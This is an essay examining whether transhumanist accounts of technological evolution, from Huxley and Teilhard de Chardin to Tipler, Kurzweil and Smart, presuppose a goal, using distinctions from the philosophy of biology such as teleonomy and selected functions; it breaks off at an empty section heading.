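# Do rising order, complexity and intelligence imply a goal? Teleology in transhumanist accounts of technological evolution

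## Direction, progress, function and goal: the distinctions needed

Transhumanism is the view that human beings can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of their present bodies and minds. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in a 1957 essay. From the late 1980s, the philosopher Max More built a movement around a version of the idea, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership with forecasts of machines more intelligent than people. Many transhumanists hold no theory of history, but these four see technology as continuing what biology began. They use "technological evolution" to mean the change of tools and techniques over many generations of design, as people copy what works, vary it, drop what fails and use older devices to build newer ones. They treat the change from cells to brains and the change from stone tools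 to computers as parts of a single process, throughout which something grows that they variously call order, complexity or intelligence.

Kurzweil writes that evolution creates patterns of increasing order, and he uses "order" to mean information that fits a purpose. Describing a trend does not require supposing a goal, since a geologist can report that rivers deepen their valleys without supposing that rivers want deep valleys. But "order" and "purpose" are words people use about plans, and a reader who meets them in a story that ends with superhuman intelligence may well conclude that evolution was aiming at that ending. Whether Kurzweil's claim implies a goal depends on what "goal" means, and the word has at least four senses. Distinguishing these senses requires some vocabulary from philosophy and biology.

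### Direction, trend, law and progress

A directional account describes a long process as changing overall in one direction on some measure. It requires only a measure, a period, and values of the measure at different times within that period, and it allows for setbacks.

A trend is a net change over a stated period, and it may stop or reverse. Suppose the adults of some country grew ten centimetres taller in a century. Nothing in that fact settles what will happen in the next century; for that one would have to know about diet, disease and the limits of human growth. A law is a claim of another kind: whenever certain conditions hold, a certain change will occur. Heat a gas in a sealed, rigid container and its pressure rises, this year or in a billion years. Someone who knows the law can predict the next case by checking the conditions, while someone who knows only the trend has to hope that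 whatever produced it is still at work. (Karl Popper's attack on theories of historical destiny rests largely on this difference.)

Progress adds a judgement of value to direction. Most later writers start from the definition given by the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala, which Moya and Latorre (2024) set out in *Francisco J. Ayala*: progress is a systematic change in some feature, along a sequence of living things, such that the later members improve on the earlier ones. Directional change can therefore occur without progress. Ayala's "better" need not mean morally good, since a lineage can also improve by becoming more efficient, more abundant or more complex. Moya and Latorre also stress that he means an improvement *of* something, not an improvement *toward* something, so progress in his sense needs no destination.

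Progress does need a standard. One has to choose a feature by which to rank organisms and then, as *Science and Progress* points out, decide which end of the ranking counts as better, which fossils cannot settle. *Human Evolution and Progress*, a short text from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, notes that bacteria can synthesise all their own components, whereas humans depend on other organisms. Humans rank highest by the ability to take in and process information about the environment, but the same history looks like a decline if the standard is chemical self-sufficiency. Philosophy Now's *Evolution or Progress* asks whether whales' ancestors made progress when they went from fins to legs or when they later went from legs back to fins, and answers that neither change was progress.

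According to *Evolutionary Progress*, distinguishing direction from improvement resolves much of the old dispute over evolutionary progress, but not all of it. One remaining question is whether the standard for improvement has to come from the observer. De Cesare (2026), in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, argues that it does not, because evolutionary theory itself involves kinds of value, which she calls organic value, that make it meaningful to speak of improvements in living beings. She may be right, since a sharper eye may be good for a hawk whatever any biologist prefers. But that is an improvement for hawks, and it takes a further argument to show that the whole history of life is heading somewhere good.

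### Entropy and natural selection

Entropy and the second law of thermodynamics come up constantly in this literature. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts are compatible with its large-scale state. In Boltzmann's formula, S = k log W, the entropy S grows with the logarithm of that number, W, and k is a constant. A gas spread through a room has higher entropy than one crowded into a corner because its molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways. The second law says that the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, does not decrease. Strictly, a noticeable decrease is possible but too improbable to expect in practice. A system that is not isolated can lose entropy as long as its surroundings gain at least as much, as happens with refrigerators and growing plants.

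The second law of thermodynamics is a useful example of direction by itself. It is a law, not merely a trend, yet hardly anyone thinks that a hot iron bar improves as it cools, or that it cools for the sake of anything.

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that raise reproduction then become more common. Ernst Mayr, one of the architects of modern evolutionary theory, wrote in *The Idea of Teleology* (1992) that selection works on the individuals of the present generation, and so in effect starts anew each time. What it favours changes with circumstances, so lineages zigzag, and it often leads them into fatal dead ends. Mayr accepted that selection is a process of optimisation, but said it has no definite goal. He also showed how to rewrite biologists' purposive sentences without the purpose. For example, "Species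 evolved barriers to interbreeding in order to protect their genetic integrity" becomes the claim that individuals that avoided hybridising left more offspring than those that did not.

None of this rules out a long-run direction. A process without foresight can produce more of something, such as complexity, over a billion years. Whether that increase requires a push in one direction or only undirected spread from a simple starting point is a separate question.

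### How goal-talk became respectable

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or process by the end it serves or moves toward. Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), but such explanations are ancient. Plato described a divine craftsman who imposed order on the world from outside. Aristotle found ends within living things; for example, the adult is the end of the fertilised egg. The standing objection is that the adult does not exist yet when the egg divides. If the adult explains the division, then it seems that either the future acts on the past or somebody had the adult in mind, and embryologists reject both possibilities.

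*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, defines teleological behaviour in three steps. Behaviour is active if the behaving object is itself the source of the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that signals from the goal correct the object's course according to the remaining error. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of an attempt by two of the three, during the Second World War, to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

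A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock itself is not goal-directed, because its hands are not moving toward a final condition. A torpedo that homes on its target is goal-directed, and this requires no backward causation, since its rudder responds to the current error. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had been discredited mainly because people defined it as a cause that comes after its effect. Without that definition, a teleological system can be as deterministic as any other. They also found that such machines and people can fail in similar ways. A machine with too little damping overcorrects and overshoots further each time, and a patient with damage to the cerebellum, carrying a glass of water to his mouth, swings his hand in wider and wider arcs until the water spills.

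The weak point is the phrase "signals from the goal". In *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, Larry Wright relays an objection by the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A man gropes in the dark for matches that are not there, and a rat keeps pressing its lever after the psychologist has stopped replacing the pellets. Both behave purposefully, but there is no object to send signals in either case. One can repair the account by treating the goal as a state stored inside the system, which the system compares with its present condition. But then one must explain what makes that stored state the system's *goal* rather than another fact about its wiring.

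In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic" instead of "teleological", so that biologists could recognise and describe their end-directedness without implying that the ends cause anything. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, finds that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used the adjective in much the same way two decades earlier, and he complains that Pittendrigh was unfair to Aristotle, who never confused ends with productive causes. Still, he thinks it is worth separating description from explanation. Biologists can say that the turtle swims to the shore in order to lay her eggs before they have any theory of why turtles do this, and the description stands even if their first theory turns out wrong. Others soon broadened the term, and it is most useful in a broad sense, as goal-like behaviour or structure that a mechanism such as natural selection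 produces without foresight.

Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis*, objected that philosophers treated "teleological" as the name of one thing when people had applied it to several. He used "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end point merely by following natural laws, such as a stone falling, a bar cooling or uranium decaying. It makes no sense to ask what these processes are for. Teleonomic processes, in his restricted sense, are goal-directed because of a program, meaning coded information that exists before the process starts and controls it. A migrating bird's goal is therefore already present in the bird rather than in the future. Mayr's later restatement had four categories: these two, the adapted features of organisms, and cosmic teleology, the idea that the world as a whole is heading for a goal. He thought nothing belonged in the last category.

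This account depends heavily on the notion of a program, which critics challenged. They asked why we should not say that a dropped stone has a program for falling, since its fall is predictable. Mayr replied that a stone that falls on a mountain path and kills a walker would then have a program for killing him. His reply shows that predictability is not enough for having a program, but it leaves open exactly what is. Biologists today are also less confident that a genome contains anything as definite as a set of instructions.

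In "Functions" (1973), Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The definition is not circular because it is a claim about history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and the animals that had them left descendants. An effect of the earlier hearts explains the presence of the later ones, and every cause comes before its effect. Godfrey-Smith (1993) wrote in *Functions* that Wright's article "decisively re-oriented" the debate. In his view, much of the later literature has refined Wright's idea, sometimes against its writers' wishes.

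Wright's account needed refining. A man's obesity may keep him from exercising and persist because it does so. This fits Wright's wording well enough, but preventing exercise is not the function of obesity. The usual remedy is to require that selection, natural or deliberate, kept the trait or design over alternatives because of the effect. This report calls such an effect a selected function.

### A river, a thermostat, a heart and an engineer

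A process can reliably reach the same end point without having a goal. A river runs downhill to the sea, and if its bed is blocked, the water will often take another route. Some philosophers took this kind of persistence as the mark of a goal. R. B. Braithwaite, in Wright's summary, counted a system as goal-directed if it would reach the same result from the same start under a variety of surrounding conditions. This is too broad. Mayr objects that such a definition would make a river teleological, and Wright adds that a lump of clay will hit the same spot on the floor both in still air and in winds that happen to balance. The river stores no target, gets no signals from the sea that correct its course, and is not there *because* it reaches the sea.

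Wolfram Science's *Teleology* notes that physics has long contained principles that look like purposes, such as the principle of least action. Of the paths a thrown stone might take between two points, it takes one that makes a certain quantity stationary, in simple cases the smallest possible. But the ordinary equations of motion, which work from instant to instant, give the same path. So being able to describe a process, including evolution, as minimising or maximising something is no evidence that the process has a goal.

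A thermostat is a harder case, because the accounts disagree. It compares the temperature of the room with a set value and switches the heating by the difference, so on the feedback account it is a clear example of teleological behaviour. Mayr at first allowed human artefacts into the teleonomic class and later decided that they were only analogues. (I doubt that a good reason exists for shutting them all out, since he also held that a program's origin has no bearing on whether it is one.)

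On Wright's account, the thermostat's function is to keep the room at the set temperature because someone chose to install it for that purpose, though the thermostat itself has no stake in the temperature.

The feedback account does not explain why pumping is the heart's function and the thumping sound is not. Nerves and hormones adjust the heart's rate by feedback, but the beating itself is more like the ticking of a clock. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives a version of Ernest Nagel's older analysis that translates "the heart has the function of pumping blood" into a statement that the heart is necessary for the pumping. But the heart is just as necessary for the sound, so this analysis does not distinguish the two. Wright distinguishes them by their history, since selection kept hearts because they pumped, and the sound was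 a side effect.

The engineer has goals in the fullest sense. She pictures a lighter bridge before any such bridge exists, and that picture, a present state of her brain, guides what she does. It can guide her even if the thing she pictures can never exist, so she could spend her life trying to build a perpetual motion machine. She can also accept a worse design this year because she foresees a better one next year. Selection cannot favour a variant now for the sake of a later benefit, so this is a real difference between technological and biological evolution. But her foresight covers only what she thinks about. She wants the bridge, and perhaps the fee, and most likely has no view about the next thousand years of engineering.

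### Orthogenesis

The theory of orthogenesis attributed evolutionary trends to an intrinsic drive, which was supposed to carry a lineage in one direction even when the results did not benefit it. The giant antlers of the extinct Irish elk were a favourite example. The theory had a large following from the late nineteenth century into the twentieth, partly, according to Mayr, because people who accepted evolution but rejected natural selection were looking for any other mechanism. Some versions were openly mystical, while others appealed only to physical limits on how organisms can vary. The second kind deserves separate treatment because such limits can give evolution a direction without giving it a goal, just as a bent axle can make a cart veer left without the cart aiming at anything there.

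The theory collapsed in the 1930s and 1940s, when biologists combined genetics with natural selection in what is called the evolutionary synthesis. Mayr credits George Gaylord Simpson, Bernhard Rensch and Julian Huxley with the main arguments. On closer study, the fossil record did not contain the perfectly straight series that the theory required. Some seemingly excessive structures followed from ordinary rules of growth, in which one part grows faster than the whole body, so a bigger deer has disproportionately bigger antlers. The claim that the structures were harmful did not hold up either, and no genetic mechanism could supply the drive.

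Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", believed in evolutionary progress all his life. This is consistent with his place on that list, because these biologists gave up the idea of an inner drive toward a goal, and one can do that and still think that life has, on the whole, moved in some direction. Mayr grants that there is no question, descriptively, about what happened between the first bacteria and human beings. He thinks that natural selection explains it, and he leaves open whether anyone should call it progress.

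### Four things that "presupposes a goal" can mean

Take again the claim that evolution produces more order, and suppose a critic replies that it presupposes a goal.

The critic may mean only that somebody chose the measure. A person decided to track order and to call more of it "higher", much as someone might rank mountains by height rather than age. Every claim of progress involves such a choice, and so do many claims of mere direction, if the measure was picked because its user cares about it. The choice implies that the measurer has a goal or an interest, but not that the thing measured has one. The natural way to challenge such a claim is to propose another measure and see whether it shows the same direction.

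The critic may instead mean that the order consists of parts that are *for* something, such as hearts and the valves in veins. The claim then presupposes selected functions. Such functions exist, but each belongs to a trait or design that has a history of selection. The history of life as a whole has no such background. Cosmic history could have a selected function only if there had been rival histories and ours had been kept because of something it did.

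Technological evolution also involves agents with goals of their own, such as engineers, buyers and, in a looser sense, firms and governments. These goals are real, but they do not imply that the process as a whole has a goal. Drivers who each want to get home can together produce a traffic jam that none of them wanted. A transhumanist who works to fill the universe with intelligence has adopted the whole trend as a personal cause, but this does not give the trend itself a goal.

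The last possibility is a final end, a state toward which the whole process, perhaps all of cosmic history, is directed. This is the strong reading, and the one people usually have in mind when they use "teleological" as a criticism. It requires something that directs the process. A last stage is not enough, even if it is certain to come, since a cooling iron bar also has a last stage. Mayr considers two candidates for what directs the process, a planner and a built-in program. He argues that the irregularities of evolution count against a program and that natural laws explain the facts well enough to make both unnecessary. Anyone defending a final end has to answer that argument or name a third candidate. Rising trends, working organs and purposeful engineers are all compatible with there being no final end.

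## Accounts that name an end point, from Huxley and Teilhard to Kurzweil

### Julian Huxley: a direction, then a destiny

Julian Huxley believed in evolutionary progress but denied that anything directed it, yet he concluded that humanity had a destiny. Whether these views are consistent depends partly on what he meant by progress.

Huxley (1942), in *Evolution*, wanted a definition of progress that did not start from human beings. He proposed to find what the animals biologists called "higher" had in common, then check whether the main changes in the fossil record had led toward those features. He ruled out adaptation and survival because "lower" forms have them just as much. Complexity was a better criterion, but many complex types had died out or stopped changing. The fossils showed a succession of dominant groups, each of which branched into many forms while its rivals dwindled. In the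 sea, trilobites gave way to sea-scorpions and eventually to fish; on land, amphibians gave way to reptiles and reptiles to mammals.

Huxley compared later dominant groups with earlier ones and found two kinds of improvement. The later groups had more control over their surroundings, through speed, strength, sharper senses and finally hands. They also depended less on their surroundings. The blood of simple marine animals is as salty as the water around them and changes with it, whereas the higher fish keep their internal chemistry almost constant, and birds and mammals also keep their temperature constant. He therefore defined evolutionary progress as a rise in the upper level of biological efficiency, where efficiency means control over the environment and independence from it.

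Because Huxley's claim was only about the "upper level", the survival of simple organisms did not count against it. He argued that the car is likewise an advance on the horse-drawn cart, even though carts and pack animals remain better for some jobs. He also distinguished progress from specialisation, which improves an animal for one way of life but closes off others, as with the horse's legs and teeth.

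The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had suggested that talk of progress was mostly man patting himself on the back. Huxley answered that even a philosophical tapeworm would have to admit that it was a degenerate blind alley. His answer is not fully convincing, because he chose his sample of "higher" animals by following how biologists already used the word. At one point he also calls the trends leading to man progressive because man is the latest dominant type. If some other animal displaced us, a different set of trends would presumably count as progressive. Someone could also accept every fact about control and independence and still ask why animals should be ranked by them.

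Huxley explained progress by natural selection alone. He wrote that the purpose people see in evolution is only apparent, as much a product of blind forces as the tides, and that "purposes in life are made, not found." He also thought that almost every route to further progress had closed. Insects breathe through air tubes that keep them too small for large brains, birds' forelimbs had become wings instead of hands, and most mammals had specialised. He concluded that conceptual thought could have arisen in only one lineage, and would most probably never arise again if humanity died out. If one epidemic might have permanently prevented conceptual thought, it is hard to see how the whole history of life could be directed toward it.

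In "A Re-definition of Progress", an essay in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), Huxley extended the account to the cosmos. He divided evolution into three sectors, each changing much faster than the one before. Lifeless matter changes by physical interaction, living things by natural selection, and human societies by cumulative tradition. He put the life of a star at about 10¹² years and the whole evolution of life at about 2 × 10⁹ years. A major cultural change took about a million years early in the Stone Age, a century in historic times, and a decade or less in his own day, and he saw no sign of the acceleration slowing.

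He still insisted that we have "no right" to regard the trend as a cosmic purpose or a divine intention. In 1942 he had written that progress might continue but was not inevitable. Now he called it probably inevitable in human affairs for a considerable time, meaning that the highest level reached would keep rising, though with serious setbacks and not in every culture. He thought it would end if, for example, a microbe killed everyone or the earth's temperature fell far enough. He also denied that this kind of inevitability made effort pointless, since progress would come through human choice and effort.

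*Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) reports that Huxley first sketched transhumanism in February 1951, as a new religion for the future. *Transhumanism* (Huxley, 1957) opens with the universe becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. Huxley writes that it is as if man had been made managing director of the business of evolution without being asked. Man cannot refuse the job, which Huxley calls his "inescapable destiny".

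On this reading of Huxley, humanity is responsible for directing evolution, but evolution has no final end. Human beings cannot escape the job, because they now affect the course of evolution even when they neglect it, but the result is still open. In Huxley's comparison with an egg-cell, the egg unfolds automatically before birth, but what a person makes of himself afterwards is not predetermined and can turn out badly. Huxley also says that the species can transcend itself "if it wishes".

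The essay does not always fit this reading. Huxley says that man's task is to realise the world's "inherent potentialities" as fully as possible, and he ends by looking forward to humanity fulfilling its "real destiny". But the world has the potential for plague and torture as well as music, so Huxley had clearly used human values to choose among the potentialities before he called their realisation a destiny. That is consistent with his view that people make their purposes, but it also means that no discovery about the past could refute the destiny. Critics can dispute his claims that control and independence have risen or that people now steer evolution, but to reject the destiny itself they have to propose a better aim.

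### Teilhard de Chardin: an end that already exists

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin was a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who worked at the site in China where the Peking man fossils were found. His book *The Phenomenon of Man* came out in French in 1955, the year he died, and in English in 1959 with an introduction by Huxley. Unlike Huxley, Teilhard believed that the universe had a final end. His central principle, the law of complexity and consciousness, holds that consciousness increases with the complexity of material organisation.

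The biologist Peter Medawar despised the book, but his 1961 review of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man* reconstructs its argument with ample quotation. Teilhard starts from the premise that evolution never produces anything wholly new, so whatever appears late must have existed earlier in some dim form. Since human beings are conscious, he concludes that every particle of matter has some rudiment of a mind. He distinguishes the "tangential" energy that physicists study from "radial" or spiritual energy, which belongs to the inner side of things and increases as they become more complex. Evolution, for him, is the growth of radial energy and therefore an ascent toward consciousness, whose main line runs through nervous systems to the primates and man.

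Teilhard thought that at certain thresholds a tiny outward change could bring an enormous inward one, as a little more heat turns water at boiling point into steam. He explained the first human thought this way. He concluded from the rise of consciousness so far that it must culminate in a supreme consciousness, which he called Omega. Love would join individual minds to Omega, centre to centre, without dissolving them.

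Final causes face the old objection that the future cannot act on the present. Teilhard avoids it by holding that Omega already exists and acts in thinking beings now, though it also grows as souls join it. His account therefore has both things a final end needs, a destination and something that draws the process there. But he then has to defend the claim that Omega exists now. Medawar quotes him as saying that we should be able to detect Omega as an excess of personal, extra-human energy, but it is far from clear what observation would count as failing to find this energy.

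Medawar called the greater part of the book nonsense and spent much of the review on its prose, but his arguments deserve attention apart from his temper. He complained that Teilhard used words such as "energy", "force" and "dimension" as metaphors while relying on the authority they have in physics. Teilhard describes consciousness as a form of energy in one passage and elsewhere as a dimension or something made of particles. A quantity like that has no unit, so nobody could ever find that it had decreased. Teilhard also wrote that complexity rises in geometrical progression from the simplest animals upward, but later in the book he described the first cells as already "infinitely complex". Medawar remarked that this left little room for complexity to increase.

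Teilhard's treatment of exceptions weakened his argument even more. He set plants aside because they have no nervous system in which he could trace the ascent, and he was uneasy about insects. In Medawar's paraphrase, every line of evolution tends toward bigger brains, except those that don't. It is legitimate to choose to study the lineages with large brains, but that choice is not evidence that life as a whole has a main line.

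Even if consciousness really does rise, it need not reach a highest point. A quantity can rise forever without reaching a maximum, or it can stop at any level. Teilhard assumes the end point that his argument was supposed to establish when he uses the word "culminate".

Medawar did think part of Teilhard's account could be rescued. If "radial energy" meant information in the engineers' sense, one could say that a fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. He even suggested that genetic material might spontaneously tend to produce variants more elaborate than circumstances required. If he was right, evolution would have a built-in tendency toward complexity that didn't depend on minds in molecules or on Omega as an end point.

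The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was less harsh. According to the extract in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he found luminous passages in the book but thought it so ambiguous that people with opposite views could read it with equal enthusiasm. Teilhard also had defenders. A review of C. E. Raven's *Teilhard de Chardin Scientist and Seer* relates that Medawar had deeply offended Raven, probably because he would not take Teilhard's intellectual standing seriously. Huxley praised Teilhard's logic and in effect accepted his view that evolution rises, but he could not follow him to its end point or in reconciling evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity.

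### Tipler's physical Omega Point

The physicist Frank Tipler used Teilhard's term in a cosmological theory, set out most fully in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). His Omega Point is the last state of a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Intelligent life would spread throughout the universe and steer the collapse so that all regions stayed in contact and the contraction was uneven. The unevenness would supply energy, and this supply would grow faster than the energy required for each computing operation. Life could then perform infinitely many operations in a finite time and would never experience an end. Tipler thought it would use this capacity to recreate everyone who had ever lived.

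In this account, gravity and the determination of living things to survive both drive the process. Tipler gave critics much more to test than Teilhard had. In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and a universe that expands forever has no final collapse for life to steer. Tipler later proposed that life might reverse the acceleration by annihilating matter on a vast scale, but no evidence suggests that it could. He had also predicted that the Higgs boson would have a mass of about 220 billion electronvolts, but when physicists found the particle in 2012, its mass was about 125 billion.

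### Kurzweil's six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes cosmic history as a history of patterns of information, divided into six epochs. In the first, the epoch of physics and chemistry, atoms and molecules hold the information. The second begins with life, which stores information in DNA. The third begins with brains. Animals can detect patterns and record them in their nervous systems, and eventually human beings can model the world and plan changes to it. The fourth is the epoch of technology. In the fifth, which begins with the Singularity, human and machine intelligence merge. In the sixth, titled "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads out from the earth and reorganises matter and energy for the best computation that physics allows.

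Kurzweil says that each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before to create the next, a mechanism he calls "indirection". For example, DNA built brains, and brains designed tools. This is a reasonable description of what happened but a weaker explanation of why the next stage had to come, because one capability can make another possible without making it likely. All known cellular life uses DNA, but most of it has not evolved a brain, even over billions of years.

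Different mechanisms drive the change at different stages. Ordinary chemistry drives it in the first epoch and natural selection in the second. People with plans of their own build the technology of the fourth, and in the sixth the future intelligence would presumably expand because it wanted to. Each of these mechanisms can be examined, but none directs the whole sequence. Kurzweil does remark that the constants of physics are "precisely what they need to be" for order and complexity to increase, and a designer who chose them for that reason would be directing the sequence. But he mentions a divine hand only as something that others see, alongside the alternative that observers can find themselves only in a universe that permits observers.

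His language is stronger than his mechanism. He calls the saturation of matter with intelligence "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe", and a later section of the book has the heading "Intelligence as the Destiny of the Universe". Later still he writes that, as he sees it, the purpose of the universe is the same as the purpose of our lives, namely to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge. He also compares the qualities that evolution increases with those that believers ascribe to God without limit, and says that evolution moves toward this ideal without ever quite reaching it. (Critics who call the Singularity a religion in disguise make much of that passage.)

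"Destiny" here can be read as a confident forecast, and "purpose" as a statement of what Kurzweil values. Both readings are coherent, and neither requires the universe to aim at anything. But the phrase "purpose of the universe" is hard to read this way because it ascribes the purpose to the universe, not to Kurzweil. Taken literally, it means that the universe has a final end, but it leaves out what draws the world toward that end, which Teilhard at least supplied.

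Kurzweil concedes that the speed of light may limit how fast intelligence can spread, although he hopes for a way around it. He also says that the Singularity will strengthen our destructive inclinations as well, "so its full story has not yet been written." If so, the sixth epoch depends on what people and machines choose to do, and a war could prevent it. Kurzweil further argues that we are probably alone in the universe, because an older technological civilisation would already have filled its surroundings with visible engineering. The awakening of the whole cosmos would then depend on one species, much as Huxley's progress did. Huxley took this dependence as a reason for care, and it might also have given Kurzweil a reason to hesitate before using the word "destiny".

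It would be evidence against the forecast if astronomers found old, advanced civilisations that had not spread, if intelligence reached its limits long before it could rework a galaxy, or if the agents able to expand did not want to. None of these discoveries would be evidence against the claim that the universe has a purpose, unless someone first specified which facts would give a universe a purpose.

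In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) Kurzweil keeps the six epochs. He describes the last as the spread of our intelligence through the universe, which turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organised for the greatest possible density of computation. He has more to report about machine intelligence than he did two decades earlier, but no new evidence about the direction of the cosmos, because everything that happened between the two books took place within the fourth epoch or at most at the edge of the fifth.

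### How much do the transhumanists owe to Teilhard?

Teilhard and Kurzweil both describe matter that grows more complex, produces minds, crosses a threshold into collective superhuman thought, and finally fills the cosmos with intelligence. The philosopher Eric Steinhart describes this similarity in "Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism" (2008). He says Teilhard favoured both genetic engineering and intelligence technology, anticipated a worldwide network of computation and communication, and was almost surely the first to discuss an acceleration of technical progress toward a singularity. He also says that Barrow and Tipler, Moravec and Kurzweil have taken up Teilhard's work, and he urges secular transhumanists to study it, partly because they will have to deal with Christianity in any case.

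Tipler certainly drew on Teilhard, since he took Teilhard's term and discussed his ideas at length. Huxley certainly knew Teilhard's work too, but the borrowing went both ways. Teilhard credited Huxley with the expression that man is evolution become conscious of itself. Huxley also had his own account decades before he wrote his introduction to Teilhard's book. Dunér reproduces graphs that Huxley drew in 1917, in which progress speeds up at a critical point where mental properties become more useful for survival than bodily ones. Medawar found that Huxley did little in the introduction except point out parallels between Teilhard's thinking and his own.

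The case for direct influence is weakest for Kurzweil. When he reviews earlier writing on the Singularity, he names the mathematicians John von Neumann, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, then Moravec, the writer Damien Broderick and the futurist John Smart, but not Teilhard. Teilhard's ideas may still have reached him indirectly through Tipler or Moravec. But von Neumann and Good started from the speed of technical change and from machines that design machines, and someone who extends that line of thought far enough will arrive at a universe full of intelligence without reading theology. Even Huxley's influence on the later movement is hard to trace because, as Dunér notes, present-day transhumanists seldom refer to him at length. Steinhart shows a real similarity of structure, but it could come from borrowing or from several people extrapolating the same rising curve.

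### Acorns, embryos and universes

An acorn can only grow into an oak. It does so in different soils and weather, and it can recover from a good deal of damage. If cosmic history developed in the same way, we could describe it as heading toward an end point without assuming a planner or causes in the future.

John Smart calls the unpredictable part of any long process "evolutionary" and the predictable part "developmental". Identical twins, for example, have different fingerprints, but both have ten fingers and both go through puberty. Smart thinks that the universe likewise has countless accidental features and a few stages that it was bound to reach, including intelligence. In 2008 he founded the Evo Devo Universe community with the philosopher Clément Vidal to study both kinds of process at every scale. In the proceedings of its first conference, *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*,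 edited by Vidal (2009), the biologist Stanley Salthe even recommends using Aristotle's final causes to analyse complex systems. Gertrudis Van de Vijver replies that Kant and Husserl would be better guides.

The comparison depends on why acorns develop as they do. Their development is goal-directed because earlier acorns varied, those that grew into working oaks left more acorns, and their descendants inherited the traits that made the difference. As far as anyone has observed, the universe did not descend from earlier universes or compete with others. A process can also go through a regular sequence without carrying out a plan, as a cooling iron bar does, so the regular sequence from hydrogen to stars, and from stars to heavier elements and planets, is not enough to show that the universe has a goal.

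Smart builds on the physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, in which each black hole produces a new universe whose physical constants differ slightly from those of its parent. Universes whose constants favour black holes leave more offspring, so after many generations most universes will be good at making black holes. Smart adds the claim that advanced civilisations compute with ever less matter, energy, space and time, a trend he calls MEST compression, until they reach densities like those of black holes. Intelligence would then be part of how universes reproduce.

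The mathematician Louis Crane had already conjectured that future civilisations would want to make black holes. When Vidal asked whether they would do so for energy or to produce universes, Crane answered that energy now interested him more. If making black holes for energy also produced new universes, selection would favour universes that gave rise to such civilisations, because they would leave more descendants, whether or not anyone intended it. Vidal developed the other possibility, in which intelligent beings set out to produce new universes, and called it "cosmological artificial selection".

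Smart's answer supplies what the bare comparison lacked. If it were true, intelligence could have a selected function in the universe in the same sense that the heart has one in the body. But nobody has observed a universe being born in a black hole or found a way to compare our constants with those of a parent universe. Smolin did make a prediction that astronomers could check. If a universe is tuned to make black holes, stellar remnants should collapse easily, so neutron stars should have a fairly low maximum mass. Astronomers have since measured some with masses above the limit he first gave.

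Giving minds a role adds another guess to Smolin's. Dying stars already make enormous numbers of black holes, so selection would favour intelligence only if civilisations added noticeably to the total. Otherwise minds would be a by-product, like the sound of the heart.

If all of this were true, each universe would have a developmental goal, but that goal would be reproduction. Intelligence would be a means to it, just as an oak's flowers are a means to the oak's reproduction. The family of universes, like the family of oaks, would have no goal. Our own universe also might not reach the stage its ancestors reached, because development that follows a plan can still fail, as it does for most acorns, which rot or get eaten.

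Smart also expects advanced intelligence to move inward, into small, dense places where outsiders would lose sight of it, whereas Kurzweil expects it to spread through the stars. Evidence of engineering across whole galaxies would count against Smart's prediction. Both men start from the observation that computation has been getting faster, smaller and more efficient, but they predict opposite end points, so the trend itself cannot determine the end point.

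### Does technology want anything?

The difficulty with a single universe also applies to a single technological history. Within that history, engineers discard designs, buyers choose between products, and firms go bankrupt, and this constant selection is why particular devices have functions. But the history as a whole could follow a developmental plan only if earlier technological histories had passed the plan on. The closest thing to rival histories on earth is the separate development of the Americas and Eurasia. Those two histories, one of which overran the other, do not form a lineage, and neither inherited a plan for later technology.

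Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, says that technology has wants. He does not describe himself as a transhumanist, but *What Technology Wants* (2010) gives a directional account very like those of transhumanists. He uses "technium" for the whole system of tools, techniques and the institutions that sustain them. By "wants" he means tendencies, in the sense that a plant wants light, and he does not suppose that the technium is conscious. He lists more than a dozen such tendencies, including complexity, diversity, specialisation and sentience, but gives them no final state. He thinks they come from the structure of the physical world, historical accident and human choice.

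Kelly's plant is a better example of wanting than his technium is. Plants bend toward light because their ancestors that did so outgrew their neighbours, and they adjust when the light moves. The technium has no ancestors, and the wants Kelly ascribes to it are trends, produced mostly by people who want particular things. His best evidence is that inventors have often invented the same device independently and that separated societies made some inventions in a similar order. This suggests that physics and earlier inventions leave only a few easy next steps, just as a valley leaves a river few routes.

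Inventions that people could have made but did not are evidence on the other side. Craftsmen in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on small clay animals, but no one has found a cart from the region. The usual explanation is that its people had no draught animals.

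## Order as information that fits a purpose

Kurzweil's central term, order, means information that fits a purpose, and order increases as the fit improves. Nobody can therefore check his claim that evolution increases order without first knowing the purpose. How well a solution fits depends on what it is for. The wheels that Mesoamerican craftsmen put on clay animals were a good solution for a toy, but without draught animals, they may have been a poor solution for moving maize.

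### How Kurzweil arrives at the definition

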